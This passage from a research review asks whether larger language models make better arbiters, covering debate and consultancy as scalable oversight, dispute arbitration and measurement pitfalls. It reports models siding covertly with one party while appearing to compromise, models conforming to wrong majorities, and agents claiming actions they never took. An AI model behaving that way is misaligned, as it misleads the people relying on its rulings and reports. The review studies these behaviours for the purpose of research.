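Studies of voting show that using models from different families helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model to decide how events in prediction markets had turned out. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent voters. Combining their answers raised accuracy by 1 point, whereas independent errors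 would have allowed a gain of about 9. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries also performed worse than they would have with independent errors.

After adjusting for capability and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. Chen found a small difference. On a mix of benchmarks, the correlation (r) averaged 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On harder questions, it averaged 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. In a separate test, repeated samples of one model had an r of 0.80.

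The formula from earlier in this section turns these correlations into shared errors. Assume that the arbiter and a solver are each wrong on 20% of questions:

| Arbiter | Error correlation with the solver | Share of the solver's errors it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, sampled again | 0.80 | 84% |
| Another model from the same family | 0.40 to 0.53 | 52% to 62% |
| A model from another family | 0.38 to 0.46 | 50% to 57% |
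| A model with unrelated errors | 0 | 20% |

Most of the improvement comes from using any model other than the solver as the arbiter. Choosing one from another family adds a few more points, but the arbiter still repeats at least half of the solver's errors. These figures are correlations between individual models, so an arbiter could share somewhat more or fewer errors with a group's vote.

Combining different models can improve accuracy. In one of Chen's tests, a vote among three different models of similar accuracy beat a vote among three samples of the best model by 2.7 points on average. But when Chen combined models without matching their accuracy, the vote was on average 10 points worse than the best of the three on hard questions. Replacing a strong arbiter with a weaker one from another family may therefore add more errors than the weaker model's independence prevents.

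An arbiter from a different model family than the group may also defer to it less, although for a bad reason. When Soffer and colleagues labelled the wrong majority as models from another family, conformity fell from 13.3% to 6.9%. When the labels named the model's own family, it was 16.4%, not a significant increase. The answers were the same scripted letters each time, so the models were reacting to the label. They would presumably discount a correct majority from another family too.

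Averaged over several kinds of label, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 21.4% of the time when one member of a different group gave the right answer, compared with 16.7% when no one dissented. Having the models reason before answering removed most of these effects. Removing model names from what the arbiter reads would take less computation, but the style of models from its own family might still influence it. In *Social Dynamics*, which used no such labels, Qwen2.5-14B misled Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o did on several tasks.

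On these figures, a larger arbiter is a better choice than one from another family, provided that it is substantially more accurate. Suppose the solver is wrong on 20% of questions and a larger model from its own family on 10%. Even if all of the larger model's errors are also the solver's, it repeats only half of the solver's errors. A model from another family that is as accurate as the solver would repeat 50% to 57% of them.

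## Do larger models settle disputes better?

The agents in the earlier examples are all trying to answer a question correctly. In a dispute, each party is trying to win, so it gives the arbiter the evidence that helps its case and leaves out the rest. An advocate arguing that the mean age on the passenger list is 28.1 would explain its code at length and not mention the missing ages. A skilled advocate can also make a wrong position sound better than a right one. Some disputes, such as departments arguing over a budget, may have no right answer.

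A larger arbiter may be better at noticing what an advocate has left out, unless the advocate is also larger and so may be better at hiding it. Researchers studying disputes therefore have to consider the size of the advocates as well as that of the arbiter.

### Debates before a model judge

Much of the research on this question comes from AI safety, where a weak judge stands in for a person supervising a stronger model. It compares two formats. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In a consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

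In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges two-option questions about science-fiction stories the judges could not read. Debaters and consultants could read the stories and quote from them, and a program marked which quotes were genuine.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
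| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The consultancy result is worse than it looks. Suppose a judge believes the consultant on a share a of the questions where the consultant argues for the right answer, and on a share b of those where it argues for the wrong one. Then

accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2.

An accuracy of 54% means that the model judge agreed with the consultant only 8 percentage points more often when the consultant was right than when the consultant was wrong. For the human judges, the difference was 56 points. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many errors by human judges in an earlier experiment to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up that evidence.

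When Khan and colleagues had different models judge the same debates, GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge throughout. The judges came from several developers, so this compares capability rather than size. The judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. The accuracy tests matched each debater against a copy of itself, but parties to a real dispute are seldom so evenly matched. A strong advocate for the wrong side could face a weak one for the right side.

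The judges in that study did badly mainly because they hadn't read the story, and a larger judge would have had the same problem. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks on which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less able. It used nine tasks and four judges, from Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the main debater. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But on the tasks without hidden information, weaker judges did little or no better after a debate than when they answered the question directly.

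This is a form of the select-versus-solve comparison, with arguments in place of candidate answers. If a judge scores the same with and without the arguments, the arguments haven't helped it on balance. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is partly because developers train models to answer questions far more often than to judge debates. That was a reasonable guess about the models of 2024, but we can infer little from it about how well current models judge.

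In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how agents in a group behave. The judge found the consultant equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When a second model argued the other side, the judge was much better at spotting the wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting the right ones.

### A larger judge for the same arguments

A more recent study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), changes only the judge's size. It used Qwen3.5-122B to argue about solutions to programming contest problems, with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge. The researchers then gave the same transcripts to a 122-billion-parameter judge. They scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which weights each kind of verdict equally, much as balanced accuracy does.

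| Format | Change in macro-F1 with the larger judge |
|---|---|
| One speaker, opening statement only | +0.140 |
| One speaker, full consultancy | +0.113 |
| Two speakers, opening statements only | less than 0.005 either way |
| Two speakers, full debate | less than 0.005 either way |

The larger judge did better only when nobody argued the other side. It could probably find faults by itself that the smaller judge noticed only when a critic pointed them out. If so, an arbiter that hears both sides benefits less from being large. The researchers favour a similar explanation, that debate helps most when the critic is much better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

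Even with the small judge, the system had to run the large model to get the benefit, because the critic was the 122-billion-parameter model. The result also comes from one kind of task and only two model sizes. Both judges may have used all the helpful information in the debates, in which case only better debaters would have raised the score.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, which differ in developer as well as capability. A consultant arguing for the right answer improved both judges' accuracy, and one arguing for the wrong answer reduced it sharply. Debate was the safer format, especially for Qwen. GPT-4o did better with a strong consultant than with a weak one, while strong and weak consultants influenced Qwen about equally.

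A small judge can look adequate on an easy test. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven judges each ran a debate tournament among the same four models. Six ranked the models in the same order, and only the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, failed to separate them. Size doesn't explain Mistral's failure, because a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced the same ranking as the strongest judges. But a ranking combines many verdicts, so two judges can produce the same ranking while disagreeing about many individual debates, which an arbiter has to get right.

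In most of these studies, the judge can fall back on what it already knows. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tries to prevent this with some prompts that give the judge a prior belief about the topic and tell it to rely only on that belief and the arguments. The finding in the title seems to favour stronger arbiters, but it is hard to interpret because these prompts also tell the judge to respond from the assigned perspective throughout. A model that keeps its belief after a good argument may just be following instructions.

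### When the stronger judge joins the debate

Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate. Both judges looked at the same two responses from LLMBar, gave a verdict, and then exchanged up to three rounds of rebuttals. The researchers compared accuracy after the first round with accuracy at the end.

| Pair | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and GLM-5.1 | +31.7 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B and MiniMax-M2.7 | +30.5 points |
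| Qwen3-1.7B and mimo-v2-pro | +28.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 | +24.3 points |
| Two models from one family, or two strong models | +0.5 to +5.0 points |

These are the largest effects in the study, but the group would have done as well by skipping the debate and letting the stronger model decide. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 finished at 89.7% after debating, and GLM-5.1 got 90.0% by itself. The effects therefore don't establish that a strong model can talk a weak one into better judgment.

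It's unclear whether the debate changed the judges' opinions, because the program recorded "A" when it couldn't read a first-round verdict and kept the previous verdict when it couldn't read a later one. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, but the program can't read 40% of its first-round verdicts. About half of the substituted "A"s will be right by chance, so the judge's first-round score will be about 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. If every later verdict is readable, its score will rise to 90% even if its opinions stay the same.

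Unreadable verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B can't explain much of the 30-point rise. When its verdicts are readable, that model is right on fewer than half of LLMBar pairs, so replacing the "A"s recorded for unreadable verdicts with its real ones would not raise accuracy. The stronger partner must account for most of the improvement. Its arguments may have changed the smaller model's verdicts, the smaller model may have switched to agree regardless of the arguments, or the program may have misread some of the stronger model's own first verdicts. Yang and colleagues saved neither the raw responses nor a record of which ones the program could read, so nobody can tell these explanations apart without rerunning the experiment. They acknowledge this and present the result as a reason to keep better logs.

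### Conflicting evidence without advocates

An arbiter may also have to choose between two pieces of evidence that nobody is arguing for. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and three models from other families. Each model had to predict whether the next reading of a risk score would be high or low, given 16 earlier readings and a written summary that pointed the other way. Only one source was right. All the models did very well when they saw only the correct source, so they could understand each kind of evidence.

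Size made no consistent difference to which source the Qwen3 models followed. All four favoured the numbers over the text, and the larger ones sometimes scored below 50% when the text was right. Most models also gave more weight to whatever came last.

This is weaker evidence against large arbiters than it seems. In the basic test, the two sources covered the same period and nothing marked either as unreliable. The text was right in some cases and the numbers in others. No arbiter, however large, could average much more than 50% on such a test, so it measures which source a model prefers rather than how well it judges. The reliability test has a related flaw. The researchers made the numbers "unreliable" by blanking out half of them, but the remaining eight readings still showed a clear trend, and believing them isn't obviously a mistake.

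The recency test had the clearest rule, since both sources carried timestamps and the newer one was always right. All the Qwen3 models followed that rule well, so a larger size could help little. The models failed worst when the second source was a forecast from an outside tool. Qwen3 and Gemma often scored close to zero when the forecast came last, while Llama and Mistral did much better. However, the tool was designed to be wrong every time, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

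Size did have one benefit, consistency, which is useful in an arbiter. The 14-billion-parameter model's answers changed relatively little when Carletti and colleagues moved the problem to another field, such as finance, or rearranged the answer options.

### Disputes with a ruling on record

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people bet on events such as elections. If someone challenges the outcome of a bet, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models with web search to decide 259 of these disputes, using only information from before the vote. DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the voters 88% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o agreed 78% of the time, and a version of GPT-4o built for search agreed 71% of the time. The study didn't examine the effect of model size, and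 the top three models' totals were within four disputes of each other.

The score measures agreement with the voters, who may be wrong. One bet, with a trading volume of over $200 million, was on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. Nobody disputed that he wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, but people disagreed about whether that was a suit. The voters said no, and many traders were furious. A model that said yes would have lost a point. A larger model could raise its score on such cases by getting better at predicting the voters.

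The 90% figure is also hard to judge. Wen and colleagues don't report what a model would score by always giving the most common outcome. And only an instruction in the prompt limited what the models could look up, so some of them may have come across the result.

Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) do give that baseline in *DRAssist*. They asked three models which party had the stronger case in 104 Indian car insurance disputes and compared the answers with the final rulings. The insured person won 66% of the cases, so always siding with the insured person would score 66%.

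| Instruction to the model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the stronger party | 44% | 71% | 69% |
| Name the stronger party and rule on each demand | 45% | 69% | 78% |
| Rate every argument first, then do both | 77% | 74% | 70% |

The study doesn't test a series of models of increasing size, but it shows how much a comparison of arbiters can depend on the prompt. Mistral came last by a wide margin under the first two instructions and first under the third. With 104 cases, the 7-point gap between Mistral and GPT-4o-mini in the bottom row could be due to chance, but Mistral's 33-point improvement is too large for that. A researcher who tested two sizes of model with only one of these prompts might get the ranking backwards.

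On 351 disputes over internet domain names, the models did barely better than a baseline of always siding with the complainant, which would have been right 67% of the time. The best model was right 73% of the time. Mistral reached 67% by siding with the complainant in all but two disputes, so it missed nearly every case that the defending party won. Llama's most balanced run still recognised only 31% of those cases.

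All these scores may be somewhat inflated. The arbiters judged summaries of the disputes written by models that had been given the full documents, including the ruling. Pawar and colleagues removed the decision from the arbiters' input, but a summary written with access to the ruling may still describe the winner's arguments more favourably. The researchers also excluded insurance cases without a clear winner, which are presumably the hardest to settle.

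### Instructions of equal authority

An arbiter sometimes has to serve two parties without being told whose interests come first. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple version of this by giving each of five models two opposed roles with equal standing in one prompt, such as buyer and seller or conservative and progressive. The models were small or mid-sized and came from different families, so the results don't show what a larger model would do.

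The models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether the two roles were compatible. When given an ordinary task, they acknowledged the conflict in only 22% of answers, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in 42%. In 45% of the answers, the model took one side.

Answers that looked like compromises also often leaned towards one side. Another model rated each answer on a five-point scale from favouring one role to favouring the other. For buyer and seller, only 30% of the apparent compromises were in the middle, while 62% leaned towards the buyer and 8% towards the seller. Across all eight pairs of roles, 35% of the apparent compromises leaned towards one role.

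An arbiter that behaved like this in the budget dispute could favour one department while appearing to compromise, and the departments wouldn't know it had made a choice. The models already recognised the conflict when asked, so lack of ability isn't the main problem. More capable models might admit the conflict more often, but there is no strong reason to expect size alone to fix the problem.

The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Describing the two roles together as one made the models more likely to take a side, while listing them separately made the models more likely to answer for each role in turn. These changes were almost nine times as large as those from ordinary rephrasing.

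### Groups of people

A model can help people settle a disagreement without ruling on it. In the experiment described in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 138 groups of three people chose among three candidates for a faculty job. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, all three people saw the same four ratings, and each person also saw two that nobody else had. The researchers arranged the ratings so that each person's information favoured a different candidate, and a group could be sure of the right choice only if its members pooled their ratings.

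In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It stepped in only when it rated one of these actions as helpful enough, and it never saw the ratings. Some groups shared one facilitator, and in others each member had a private one.

| | Groups that chose correctly | Private facts shared about the best candidate (of 6) |
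|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 1.7 |
| Private facilitators | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 1.9 |
| Shared facilitator | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 2.3 |

This is good evidence that the facilitation helped, but not that a larger model helps more, because every facilitator was GPT-5 and the other groups had no facilitator. A much smaller model might do as well, since noticing that someone has gone quiet doesn't take much ability. A fixed set of reminders might also have produced part of the gain, but the experiment didn't test that.

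Some of the improvement may have come from more agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously and sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement. Accuracy rose as much with private facilitators as with a shared one, even though groups with private facilitators revealed hardly any more private facts than groups without a facilitator. The researchers suggest that these groups made better use of the information they had.

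The hiring task has a right answer, and the researchers leave open whether a facilitator would help a group when there is no right answer. Tessler and colleagues (2024) took on that harder problem in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built the Habermas Machine to write statements on political questions that a divided group could endorse. It drafts several statements from the participants' written opinions, predicts how each person would rate them, and uses the predictions to choose one. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Because that comparison was with people, it doesn't show whether a larger model would do better than a smaller one.

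Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a group's will has no single correct reading independent of the procedure used to find it. A poll, a debate and a language model can give different but reasonable pictures of what the same people want. They would use such systems to help people understand each other, and they warn against letting the output decide anything. If they are right, a larger model can't get closer to the group's true will, because there is no single true will to find. It might still write statements in which more people recognise their own views, but people can prefer a statement without agreeing to be bound by it.

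The only comparison of a larger and a smaller model on group preferences comes from simulated groups. In *AgentGR*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts which travel destination or restaurant a real group picked. Agents play the members and each ranks the options, then another agent combines the rankings into a recommendation. The system did better with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o-mini, but *AgentGR* describes the gain as modest for the difference in scale.

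The comparison is weak evidence about arbiters, because the same model also worked out each member's tastes from past choices. That step seems to matter more than the simulated group decision. On the restaurant data, the place the group chose was among the system's top ten suggestions for 66.4% of groups. This fell to 61.8% without the simulated decision and 55.0% without the detailed profiles of members' tastes. On the travel data, removing the simulated decision lowered the score by only half a point, so a better arbiter would have added little. The test also counts the group's actual choice as correct, though that may be what its most insistent member wanted.

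### Testing size when there is no right answer

None of these studies tests whether a larger arbiter settles a conflict of preferences better. A study could test this by storing one set of arguments and giving them to every model in a family, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* does. Because a conflict of preferences has no answer key, the study would have to score the arbiters on how their rulings change when the case changes.

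A researcher could test an arbiter's fairness by having it divide $100,000 between a library and a parks department, then reversing the order in which they speak. If the library gets $60,000 when it speaks first and $52,000 when it speaks second, speaking first adds $8,000 to its share. The researcher could then have a weaker model present the library's case from the same facts. If the library's share falls by another $10,000, the arbiter is rewarding skilled advocacy. If larger arbiters are fairer, both effects should shrink as arbiters get larger.

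An arbiter that always splits the money evenly would pass both tests without reading any of the case. So the researcher also has to change something that should affect the ruling. If the departments have agreed to fund the most urgent repairs first, and the library's roof starts to leak, the library's share should go up. A program can score the ruling directly when the agreed rule determines the whole division, as in Ali's policy tasks. When the rule leaves room for choice, the arbiter should say that it is making a choice, which the models in *Silent Arbitration* seldom did.

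The departments' own opinions need a separate measure. An arbiter could raise average satisfaction by pleasing one department slightly more than it angers the other, so the rating from the less satisfied department is more informative. Both departments should also rate the procedure before they learn the result, because people tend to think better of an arbiter that has just ruled for them.

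## What else changes along a size ladder?

Models of different sizes in the same family also differ in their training and in how much they write, and a test procedure can unintentionally affect them differently. Even when every model gets the same arguments or answers, any of these differences can create a gain that looks like an effect of size, or hide a real effect.

### Thinking time

In a test of three Qwen3 judges on RewardBench, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, switched the models' optional reasoning off and on. Every judge saw every pair in both orders. These are averages over the benchmark's four categories:

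| Qwen3 judge | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Computation, relative to no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 51.9% | 62.0% | 2.2 times |
| 1.7 billion | 67.6% | 77.9% | 1.8 times |
| 4 billion | 79.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 times |

Thinking added about 10 points at every size. It brought the 1.7-billion-parameter judge to within about a point of the 4-billion-parameter judge when the larger one didn't think. Computation per word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller judge did this with about three-quarters of the larger one's computation. A study that compared the smaller judge without thinking to the larger judge with thinking would find a gain of 22 points, but only about half of that would come from size.

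Thinking also affects the flip rate. When Jayarao and colleagues reversed the options, the 4-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on 16.6% of pairs without thinking and 8.7% with it.

Models of different sizes generate different amounts of thinking text, even with the same setting. In the reasoning category, turning thinking on multiplied computation by 4.3 for the 0.6-billion-parameter judge and by 2.5 for the 4-billion-parameter judge. Researchers therefore need to record how much each model wrote, as well as whether thinking was on.

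A verifier that writes a lot can look more efficient than it is. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B solve 128 mathematics problems many times, and had a copy trained as a verifier check each solution 32 times. With equal numbers of solutions, picking the solution the verifier rated highest beat a majority vote. But a check could be twice as long as a solution, so producing one solution and checking it 32 times took up to 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times as much computation as producing the solution alone. With this computation counted, verification took 8 times as much computation as the vote to match it and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%.

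A test can give every model the same token limit to isolate the effect of size, or the same amount of computation to show developers which model to choose. A 32-billion-parameter model uses about eight times as much computation per token as a 4-billion-parameter one, so an equal-computation test would let the smaller judge write about eight times as much, or vote eight times.

### Training and model generation

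A small model can also catch up through training. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to choose among candidate solutions, rewarding it when it picked a correct one. Each training pool had 2 to 16 candidates, at most half of them correct. In the tests below, every selector chose from the same pools of eight answers by the original Qwen3-1.7B:

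| Selector | Three mathematics competitions, average | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.9% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to select in mathematics | 51.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to select in code | 42.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 41.2% |
| Majority vote | 47.0% | – |

Training on mathematics closed 90% of the gap to the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, but training on code closed only a third of the gap on programming problems. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that tests of code give a noisier training signal and that comparing programs takes broader understanding.

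Alternatively, the mathematics selector may have learned to count matching answers. On the two AIME competitions, it beat the majority vote by less than 2 points. A selector can't count programs this way because they seldom match word for word. Counting isn't the whole explanation, though, because on the third competition, HMMT, the trained selector got 36% and the vote got 25%.

This result doesn't show that size is unimportant for selection, because the researchers trained only the smallest model. An 8-billion-parameter model might have kept its lead if it had received the same training. Testing this would require giving models of every size on the ladder the same selection training.

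Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes parameter counts harder to interpret. Singhi's team trained its 8-billion-parameter verifier on checks that GPT-4o had written with access to the correct solutions. The trained verifier matched the untrained version with much less computation, but some of its skill comes from a much larger model. If a developer trains its small models on the outputs of its large ones, performance will probably differ less between sizes than if each model had learned separately.

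Newer models can be better at every size, as when Qwen3-32B solved more hard mathematics problems than the older Qwen2.5-72B. A ladder will therefore exaggerate the effect of size if its largest model is also its newest, and hide it if its largest model is its oldest. But a new release doesn't always bring better judgment, since the MiniMax releases that Yang and colleagues tested barely differed as judges, possibly because the company's training focused on agents' work. The simplest control is to take all the models from one release. If that isn't possible, a researcher can add two models of equal size from different releases and compare them to estimate the effect of the release.

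### Prompts and scoring scales

Researchers usually give every model the same prompt, but a prompt can help some sizes more than others. On RewardBench's safety questions, Jayarao's team tried adding seven worked examples to the prompt, or a rubric that explained what a good refusal looks like:

| Prompt | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Gain from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
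| Question and responses only | 47.8% | 71.6% | 84.2% | 36 points |
| With seven examples | 58.0% | 79.8% | 91.7% | 34 points |
| With a rubric | 44.0% | 84.5% | 95.3% | 51 points |

The rubric helped the two larger judges a lot and made the smallest worse, perhaps because that model couldn't follow the longer instructions. With a rubric, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge did as well as the 4-billion-parameter judge without one. As with the insurance disputes, the comparison between sizes depends on the prompt, so a researcher should test several prompts at every size and report them all.

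The scoring scale can have as much effect as the prompt. Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 5. It gives answer X a 60% probability of a 4 and 40% of a 5, and answer Y a 90% probability of a 4 and 10% of a 5. If the program records only the most likely score, the answers tie at 4. If it records the average, X gets 4.4 and Y gets 4.1, so the judge prefers X.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare agents' attempts at command-line tasks. Recording only the most likely score produced ties on 26.7% of pairs, while averaging over the possible scores produced none. With that many ties, a researcher who counts them as half right instead of wrong raises the measured accuracy by 13 points. Accuracy rose from 73.1% with the coarsest scoring scale to 77.5% with 20 levels. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%, and combining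 three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them.

The judging method can change whether a large judge seems better than a small one. On pairs of robot videos, Qwen3.6-35B was right 70.8% of the time with single whole-number scores. Two models trained for robotics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were right 78.8% and 81.4% of the time. With averaged scores and eight repetitions, Qwen3.6-35B reached 87.4% and beat both. Kwok and colleagues changed the scoring and the number of repetitions together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the 16.6-point gain.

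Averaging requires the model's probability for each score, which isn't available for many commercial models. Kwok's team has a workaround for those models, but the scoring method might then change partway up a ladder with open models at the bottom and closed ones at the top.

### Evidence gathering

In all these tests, the researchers hand the judge the material to compare. When a judge has to check an agent's work on a computer, it may need to search files and logs for evidence itself. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, compared five frameworks for doing this, including their own, Sauron. They ran each framework with the same eight models to grade 100 episodes in which an AI personal assistant carried out a request. People had marked 2,586 criteria for these episodes as met or unmet, and about 30% were unmet.

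The scores are F1, which combines the share of criteria marked unmet that really are unmet with the share of unmet criteria that the judge finds. A judge that marked every criterion unmet would score about 0.46. Three of the models, Sol, Terra and Luna, are versions of GPT-5.6, listed here from most to least expensive. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, so their ladder is based on product tier.

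| Framework | Luna | Terra | Sol | Range over all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Gandalf | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Archipelago | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Autorubric | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50–0.57 |

The framework mattered far more than the model. Sauron with Luna, at $7.80 for the full run, nearly matched Gandalf with Sol, at $388. How much a better model helped also depended on the framework. Moving from Luna to Sol added 0.07 with Archipelago but 0.01 with Autorubric, which receives only the agent's request and final response.

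Sauron's lead is less certain than the differences among frameworks in general. Sanayei and colleagues set its search budgets and evidence types using 50 other episodes from the same collection, while the other frameworks ran mostly with default settings. Agent-as-a-Judge was designed for programming tasks, and with Sol it wrongly marked about 60% of satisfied criteria as unmet.

A second test kept Sol as the model and changed the information given to some of the frameworks. The researchers planted faults in recorded episodes, such as a claim to have done something the agent never did, and paired each one with a clean version. A framework's score is the share of faults it detects minus its share of false alarms. Gandalf's score rose from 0.09 to 0.67 and Autorubric's from −0.17 to 0.71 when they received the full record of the agent's actions. Many of the faults were visible only in that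 record, so some improvement was inevitable, but the test shows that better access to evidence could easily be mistaken for greater ability.

When a framework lets the judge search, a larger model may find better evidence, judge the same evidence better, or both. A researcher can separate these effects by saving the evidence that one model found and giving it to every model on the ladder.

### Unreadable replies

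A program has to turn a judge's written reply into a verdict, and small models are more likely to reply in a form it can't read. Suppose a small judge compares 100 pairs and the program can read 70 of its verdicts, of which 49 are right. A larger judge gives 100 readable verdicts and gets 75 right. The small judge's score depends on what the program does with the other 30:

| Rule for the 30 unreadable replies | Small judge's score | Larger judge's lead |
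|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 70% | 5 points |
| Count them as wrong | 49% | 26 points |
| Record "A", which is right for 3 of them | 52% | 23 points |
| Record "A", which is right for 15 of them | 64% | 11 points |
| Record "A", which is right for 27 of them | 76% | −1 point |

The same replies can make the larger judge look far better or slightly worse, depending on how they are scored. A default of "A" also inflates the flip rate, because if the program can't read the judge's reply in either order, it records "A" both times, which counts as a flip.

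Yang's team left unreadable replies out of its accuracy figures, which gives a small judge an easier test if its unreadable replies are mostly to long or difficult pairs. Sanayei's team counted missing verdicts as errors. Its own framework also marks a criterion unmet if the judge runs out of budget before deciding. Running out of budget caused only 2 of Sol's 65 errors, but it might happen more often with a weaker model.

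The best protection is to save every raw reply and report the share of unreadable ones for each model. A researcher can then give a range instead of one score, counting all the unreadable replies as wrong for the low end and as right for the high end. For the small judge in the example, the range is 49% to 79%, which is too wide to say whether the larger judge is better.

### Items that hide or exaggerate size

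A test can't show the benefit of size if it is too easy or too hard for the models. RewardBench has a category of ordinary chat questions and a harder one called Chat Hard. Jayarao's team got these results:

| Category | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, with thinking | 83.0% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard, with thinking | 46.6% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Chat Hard, without thinking | 44.5% | 46.6% | 60.1% |

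With thinking on, going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters added 3 points on Chat, where there was little room to improve, and 19 on Chat Hard. With thinking off, the two smaller judges both scored below 50% on Chat Hard and were only 2 points apart, compared with 13.5 with thinking on. Sorting the items by difficulty before the test and reporting each level separately makes these floor and ceiling effects visible.

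Wrong test labels lower a perfect judge's score and narrow the gaps between judges. If a share w of the labels on a two-option test are wrong at random, a judge that picks the correct option with probability p scores w + (1 − 2w)p. With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 95% and every gap between judges shrinks by a tenth.

Labels that are merely debatable can do more harm, because they may penalise one kind of model. Sanayei's team reviewed all 65 cases in which Sauron, running on Sol, disagreed with the human labels. In 48 of them, the model applied a criterion more strictly than the annotators did. For example, one criterion required a billing date of May 22, 2026, and the model rejected a report that gave only "May 22", but the annotators accepted it. If larger models tend to follow instructions more literally, a test with such labels would understate their ability. Reviewing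 the disagreements by hand for every model on the ladder, as this team did for its best model, would show whether that happens.

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. Larger models generally memorise more, so contamination can look like a benefit of size. Toshniwal's results allow a rough check, because the 2024 AIME problems had a year longer to get into the training data than the 2025 ones. Memorisation should therefore have made the larger selector's lead bigger in 2024, but on the same pools of Qwen3-1.7B's answers, the 8-billion-parameter selector beat the 1.7-billion-parameter one by 17.1 points in both years. This is weak evidence that contamination didn't cause the lead, because each year has only 30 problems and the models may have seen both sets. Writing new problems after all the models have finished training is a stronger control.

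The pool also changes along the ladder if each model judges its own answers. Toshniwal's figures for AIME 2024 show how much this matters:

| Whose answers the selectors judged | Qwen3-1.7B selector | Qwen3-8B selector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each selector's own | 48.8% | 86.3% | 37.5 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B's | 48.8% | 65.8% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B's | 78.8% | 86.3% | 7.5 points |

Most of the 37.5 points come from better solving. A single answer from the 8-billion-parameter model was right 76% of the time, compared with 45% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a gap of 31 points before either model selected anything. Even with a fixed pool of answers, the gain depends on solver strength, so a study should store pools from both weak and strong solvers.

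### How many items and how many rungs

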